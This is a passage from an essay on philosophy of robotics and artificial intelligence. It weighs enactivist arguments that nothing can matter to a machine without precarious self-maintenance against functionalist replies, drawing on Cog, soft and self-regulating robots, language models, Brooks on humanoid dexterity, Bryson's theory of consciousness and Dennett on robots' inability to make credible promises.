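In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Ziemke accepted that robots with bodies get around the frame problem in practice, but doubted that anything mattered to the robots themselves. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room warm because the householder wants it warm, although it behaves as if the goal were its own.

Froese and Ziemke did not think that adding a motive to the machine would help. The psychologist Domenico Parisi had described a robot with two inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. The inputs affected what the robot did, but Froese and Ziemke thought that saying the robot wanted to drink was a metaphor at best. They would presumably have judged Kismet's loneliness the same way. Dreyfus had objected to values that a programmer stores as facts, and Froese and Ziemke extended his objection to values that work as signals,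 as Cog's elbow alarm was meant to.

Their own account starts from Hans Jonas, a philosopher who had studied with Heidegger. Jonas compared an animal with a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. Both sense and move, but the torpedo exists whether or not its steering is running, while an animal exists only as long as its body keeps working. Jonas concluded that an animal is concerned with existing, unlike a torpedo, which has nothing to be concerned about.

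Enactivists define the difference with two terms. A system is *autonomous* if its processes depend on one another to keep going and together separate it, as a unit, from its surroundings. It is *precarious* if it would fall apart without this activity. A living cell is the standard example. Its chemistry builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals from drifting apart, so neither would last long without the other.

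So far this gives the cell only one standard, by which anything short of death is fine. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. A merely robust cell survives at 12 units but does nothing about it. An adaptive cell detects that the store is at 12 and falling, and acts to reverse the trend before the store reaches 10. For an adaptive cell, some conditions are worse than others even while it survives. Froese and Ziemke hold that a system needs both autonomy and adaptivity before anything can be significant to it, and they expect to find further requirements.

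### A hungry bacterium and a bumped elbow

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short runs, tumbling between them to change direction. It runs for longer when the sugar concentration around it is rising. Without food, it cannot replace its parts, which constantly break down, and it eventually dies. On the enactive view, sugar is good for the bacterium regardless of whether a biologist describes it that way.

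If Cog bumped its elbow, the alarm that Dennett described would make it pull back its arm. The alarm would protect a motor, but Cog's existence never depended on the motor. Its power came from the wall, the students could replace broken parts, and it continued to exist when it was switched off for the night. Froese and Ziemke make this point about robots generally, and add that engineers have good reason to want machines that do not disintegrate when the power fails.

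Dennett could reply that a smashed elbow would keep Cog from getting what it was designed to seek. The enactivists answer that people assigned those goals too. Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off. Its designers could add a rule that it must stay on one half. If it then crossed the middle, it would have failed by their rule, but nothing would have changed for the robot.

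The comparison is imperfect, because the bacterium's steering mechanism can also fail to serve its needs. Bacteria swim towards some substances they cannot use as food. Barandiaran and Moreno, who also trace purposes to metabolism, argue that an adaptive organism must have a regulating part that is partly decoupled from the rest. The enactivist can still say that the bacterium makes a mistake when it swims towards a substance it cannot use, because it needs food. If Cog's alarm went off when nothing had touched the elbow, that would be a mistake by the standards of the people who installed the alarm.

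This objection requires less of a machine than Dreyfus's did. He thought a machine would need a detailed model of a human body and human motives. Froese and Ziemke agreed that nobody could supply such a model, but they wanted to find the conditions that even the simplest organism meets and build something that met them. They also offered this as an answer to Brooks, who had wondered in 1997 what living systems had that his robots lacked.

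### Functionalist replies

Dennett's charge of origin chauvinism does not apply to this objection, because the enactive test concerns what a system is doing now, regardless of its origin. His atom-for-atom copy of a woman would breathe, digest and repair herself, so she would pass as soon as she existed.

A functionalist can still ask why keeping oneself in existence should be what makes things matter. Suppose doctors could give a woman a body that needed no food and never wore out. It is hard to believe she would stop caring about her children. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that their claim does not follow by strict logic, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. They also follow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in taking our own experience, and our experience of animals as agents, as evidence that animals are subjects. That is a reasonable starting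 point, but it counts animals as subjects from the outset and leaves only the status of robots open to argument.

Another objection comes from *Living systems*, which compares enactivism with the older theory of self-producing systems from which it grew. Both theories start from the observation that organisms and their surroundings continually affect each other, but the paper argues that this observation does not entitle enactivists to talk of purposes. A candle flame, for example, melts the wax that feeds it and would otherwise go out, yet few people would say that a draught is bad *for the flame*. Enactivists can reply that a flame does not monitor its condition and act to improve it. But then the difference between a flame and an organism depends largely on monitoring and acting, and engineers know how to build machines that do both.

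People also care about things that don't help keep them alive, and even about things that endanger them, such as cigarettes. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, raises the possibility that habits are autonomous. Each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next, so a smoking habit maintains itself at the body's expense. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, take up the related proposal that engineers should aim for self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, which could be a source of values. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain goals by the way such patterns maintain themselves.

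This makes the theory more believable about people, but it also helps the functionalist's case. If a habit can have something at stake, metabolism is not required, and a robot might have something at stake without it. Cog had even produced a kind of self-sustaining pattern when its arms and the Slinky kept each other in rhythm. Nobody thinks the game mattered to Cog. An enactivist would say the pattern was not precarious, because Williamson could put the Slinky away for a month and the oscillators would keep the same settings, whereas a smoker who stops for long enough may lose the habit. This difference seems real, but an engineer could remove it by making unused settings decay.

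### Machines that can be harmed

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that are vulnerable to harm. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they complained that researchers define intelligence as achieving goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things regulate themselves to stay within the conditions they can survive, which biologists call homeostasis. Damasio has long argued that feelings are how an animal's mind registers the state of this regulation. He and Man suggested giving robots soft bodies filled with sensors. A soft skin is easy to puncture, and the sensors could detect the damage. The robot would learn what to approach and avoid from the effects on its own body. They hoped such robots would have equivalents of feelings and cope better with unfamiliar surroundings.

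Cog's springs had done nearly the opposite, since they prevented damage without giving the robot any information. A soft robot of this kind would come much closer to what Dennett had in mind. An enactivist could still object that it is vulnerable without being precarious, because it can sit unused for years without harm if nobody disturbs it.

Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in *Need is All You Need* (2022), using a neural network without a robot. The network classified images of handwritten digits or clothing. Its classifications could raise or lower its own learning rate, so it had to classify correctly to stay able to learn. The researchers changed which labels went with which images during the run. Networks whose learning rate depended on their classifications adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

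This network lost some of its ability to learn if it maintained itself badly, whereas Kismet suffered no such loss when it lacked company. But the programmers had chosen which images would cause the damage, and they could restore a damaged network from a copy.

Di Paolo had tried a different approach in simulation, and he returned to it in the 2010 paper. He evolved a simulated robot that moved towards lights, and let its artificial neurons change their connections whenever their activity left a set range. Then he swapped its left and right light sensors. At first the robot turned away from the lights, which pushed its neurons' activity out of range. Their connections kept changing until, in successful cases, the robot approached the lights again, although it had not evolved to cope with swapped sensors. This behaviour is a better answer to Dreyfus's complaint about fixed responses than anything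 Cog did, because the robot reorganised its behaviour in response to a disturbance in its own workings. But Di Paolo had set the range, and a simulated neuron does not die when its activity leaves that range.

The most literal attempt is *Robot metabolism* (2025) by Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University. They built robots from bar-shaped modules that join magnetically, and the robots could grow by picking up more modules. One shaped like a pyramid added a bar that it used like a walking stick, which helped it go downhill faster. Unlike a cell, the robots did not make their own parts, which people had manufactured and charged beforehand. None of these machines meets the full enactive standard. In 2022 Kiverstein and colleagues, discussing a design proposal rather than a finished agent, wrote that even a sensitivity to what is relevant in a given context had so far proved difficult to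 engineer.

### The bet on a tiny brain

One of the Cog team's two practical bets had been that 64 small processors were within a factor of ten of the computing power needed to control the robot at human speed. Neither bet depended on what it means for something to matter to a machine.

The team never tested this bet, because it kept replacing the computers. The estimate was good for some skills. Cog's learned eye movements needed a table of only 289 entries, and each of Williamson's oscillators needed a handful of equations. Recognising what the eyes were looking at takes far more memory and processing. The neural network with which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the best-known image recognition contest in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers. Stored in the usual way, these would have filled Cog's 1994 memory almost four times over. Processors as slow as Cog's would also have needed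 many seconds per image, and Cog was supposed to move its eyes three times a second.

By that measure the team was wrong by more than Dennett's factor of ten. Engineers have since found much smaller networks that recognise objects fairly well, so a better program might have made up much of the difference. But nobody had such a program in 1994, and researchers needed far larger computers to discover that one was possible.

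Cog's mechanical parts were also an obstacle, and such parts have improved far more slowly than computers. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a computer for robots with 128 gigabytes of memory, 2,000 times what Cog had when Dennett described it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's explanation that a machine that lifts real loads cannot keep shrinking the way a circuit can. Brooks allowed that today's machines might be about four times larger than they need to be, so they could eventually become four times cheaper. A team that started Cog again today could buy a far more powerful computer, but it would still have to deal with motors, cables and broken gears.

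### The bet on learning without typing

The second bet, Dennett said, was that the "grubby details of real-world robotics" would let him and his colleagues on the Cog team avoid entering common-sense facts by hand, as the staff of Douglas Lenat's CYC project were doing. He called the question unanswered. The team was also unwilling to build in grammar. Noam Chomsky holds that children are born with a special capacity for acquiring language, but Cog was to learn it "the hard way", as our ancestors must have done.

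Builders did find a way to avoid typing in facts one by one, though it was not one that Dennett or Lenat was trying. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, over an enormous amount of writing. It has no built-in grammar and no body. It can discuss career paths without ever having walked down a path, which counts heavily against the strong reading of Lakoff and Johnson that Brooks and Stein had relied on.

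People with bodies wrote all that text, so a defender of the bet might say the knowledge came through bodies after all. That is true, and it may be why the method works, but the team claimed that the machine would have to get its knowledge through its *own* body.

Cog was meant to build up its knowledge from physical experience. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 team worked in the opposite direction, taking a model trained on text and pictures from the web and training it further to control a robot arm. Asked to choose a drink for somebody who was tired, the robot could pick out an energy drink. Dreyfus had argued that to know what a chair is, one must understand that people get tired. RT-2 had never been tired, and nobody had written it a rule about drinks, yet it did what he had doubted a machine could do without human concerns, at least in this small case. But RT-2 had no use for the drink,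 so the example settles little about whether anything could matter to a machine.

Enactivists have little reason to be troubled by this. Froese and Ziemke had already written that researchers were wrong to look for meaning in what a system knows, because the difficulty lay in what kind of thing the system was. Dreyfus's position is weaker, because he had predicted that machines without human needs would fail at ordinary human tasks.

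### Brooks against the new humanoids

The body has remained important in arguments about robots' hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that companies are wasting a great deal of money trying to train humanoid robots to use their hands. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he considers Elon Musk's idea of a general-purpose humanoid assistant "pure fantasy thinking".

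Several companies have been training their robots largely on video of people doing things with their hands. Brooks's main argument is that such video leaves out touch. A video of someone buttoning a shirt shows where her fingers go, but not how hard they press or when the button begins to slip. Brooks notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record those things in a useful form. Touch has no comparable tradition, so there is no comparable store of data to learn from.

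This is consistent with Cog, whose fingertips were supposed to have a sensitive skin. It is also a narrower claim than the project's original one, that all thought grows out of bodily experience. Brooks now has to assume only that someone learning to use her hands must feel what she is doing.

The best reply to Brooks is that sight may be enough for more tasks than he supposes. For about two decades surgeons operated with robotic instruments that gave them almost no sense of touch, and they learned to judge the pull on a thread by watching the tissue, though they had already spent their lives handling things. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a model called π0.5 had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in, using cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. Most of its training examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.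 But picking up plates and pillows is easier than buttoning a shirt, so the result does not refute Brooks. He could be wrong about the timing and still be right that robots will eventually need touch.

Brooks has a commercial interest here, as he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He expects there will be many robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. He also warns that large two-legged robots are dangerous when they fall, and advises people to stay three metres away from one that is walking. Cog's builders wanted visitors to come close and teach it, which would be difficult with a robot that is unsafe to approach.

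### Second-rate consciousness

While others argued about needs, Bryson asked whether somebody had already built a conscious robot without noticing. Her 2009 paper, *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness*, takes its title from a remark by Dennett about artificial consciousness. In it, she recalls other researchers telling her after one of Dennett's seminars that consciousness was a special kind of self-knowledge. She pointed out that ordinary debugging software can report which instruction a program is executing and every value in its memory, and nobody thinks such software is conscious.

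She concluded that consciousness has more to do with a limit, because a brain does many things at once but gives only a few of them special treatment. On her theory, most behaviour needs no search for an action, but when an animal is unsure what to do, its brain holds on to some part of the situation and searches for an action that suits it.

Bryson's most interesting evidence comes from monkeys that had learned to choose between pairs of objects in a ranked series. Younger monkeys hesitated longer when the two objects were close together in the series. Elderly monkeys chose just as accurately and faster, without the extra hesitation. But when the experimenters accidentally began rewarding one pair at random, the younger monkeys noticed and changed their choices, while the old ones carried on as before. Bryson suggests that the old monkeys were choosing automatically and that hesitation allows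 an animal to learn. She admits that this is a single experiment, and the monkeys can't report what they were aware of.

She proposes four conditions for calling a system conscious:

1. Several processes run at once and are candidates for attention.
2. The system applies some special process to the one it selects.
3. This special process does something useful, probably in deciding what to do next.
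4. The system normally keeps a memory of what it attended to as an episode, at least for a while.

Bryson thought that some humanoid robots of the time at MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Birmingham probably met all four in a crude way. These robots talked with people and picked objects off tables. Cog is a doubtful case. Its attention system selected among things to look at, but its tallies of how toys rolled were not memories of particular occasions, and its separate skills did not compete for a common search.

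Bryson makes clear that her theory does not explain what experience feels like. It also does not address whether anything matters to a robot. A robot could meet her four conditions while looking for a cup it had no reason to want. Conversely, enactivists think that sugar matters to the bacterium, but the bacterium has no episodic memory and so fails Bryson's test. Anyone who hoped that building a conscious robot would also settle whether things mattered to it would need to show why consciousness and mattering should go together.

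### Dennett on robots that cannot be hurt

Dennett moved some way towards the argument from life. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he stressed that neurons are living cells that have to work for their energy and raw materials, while a computer chip gets its power whatever it does. He thought this neediness might help to explain how brains organise themselves. He remained a functionalist, because he regarded neediness as a design feature that engineers could in principle copy. In these years he thought people should build AI systems as tools and not try to make them conscious colleagues.

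In a 2019 essay, "What Can We Do?", Dennett argued that a robot could not make a credible promise. A promise is worth something because the person who breaks it can suffer for it. Locking up a robot would hardly inconvenience it unless somebody had given it a longing to roam that it could not switch off. Taking it apart would not kill it if its software survived, because a copy could carry on. He compared robots to Superman, who is too invulnerable to have much at stake.

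In 1994 Dennett counted the copying of software among Cog's great advantages. By 2019 he saw that the same copying would leave a robot with very little to lose. The later argument is compatible with the earlier one, because a bumped elbow could still bother a robot that had a backup. But it does mean that to make a robot "responsible for its own welfare", as he had put it, builders would have to make some of its losses permanent as well as give it alarms and preferences.
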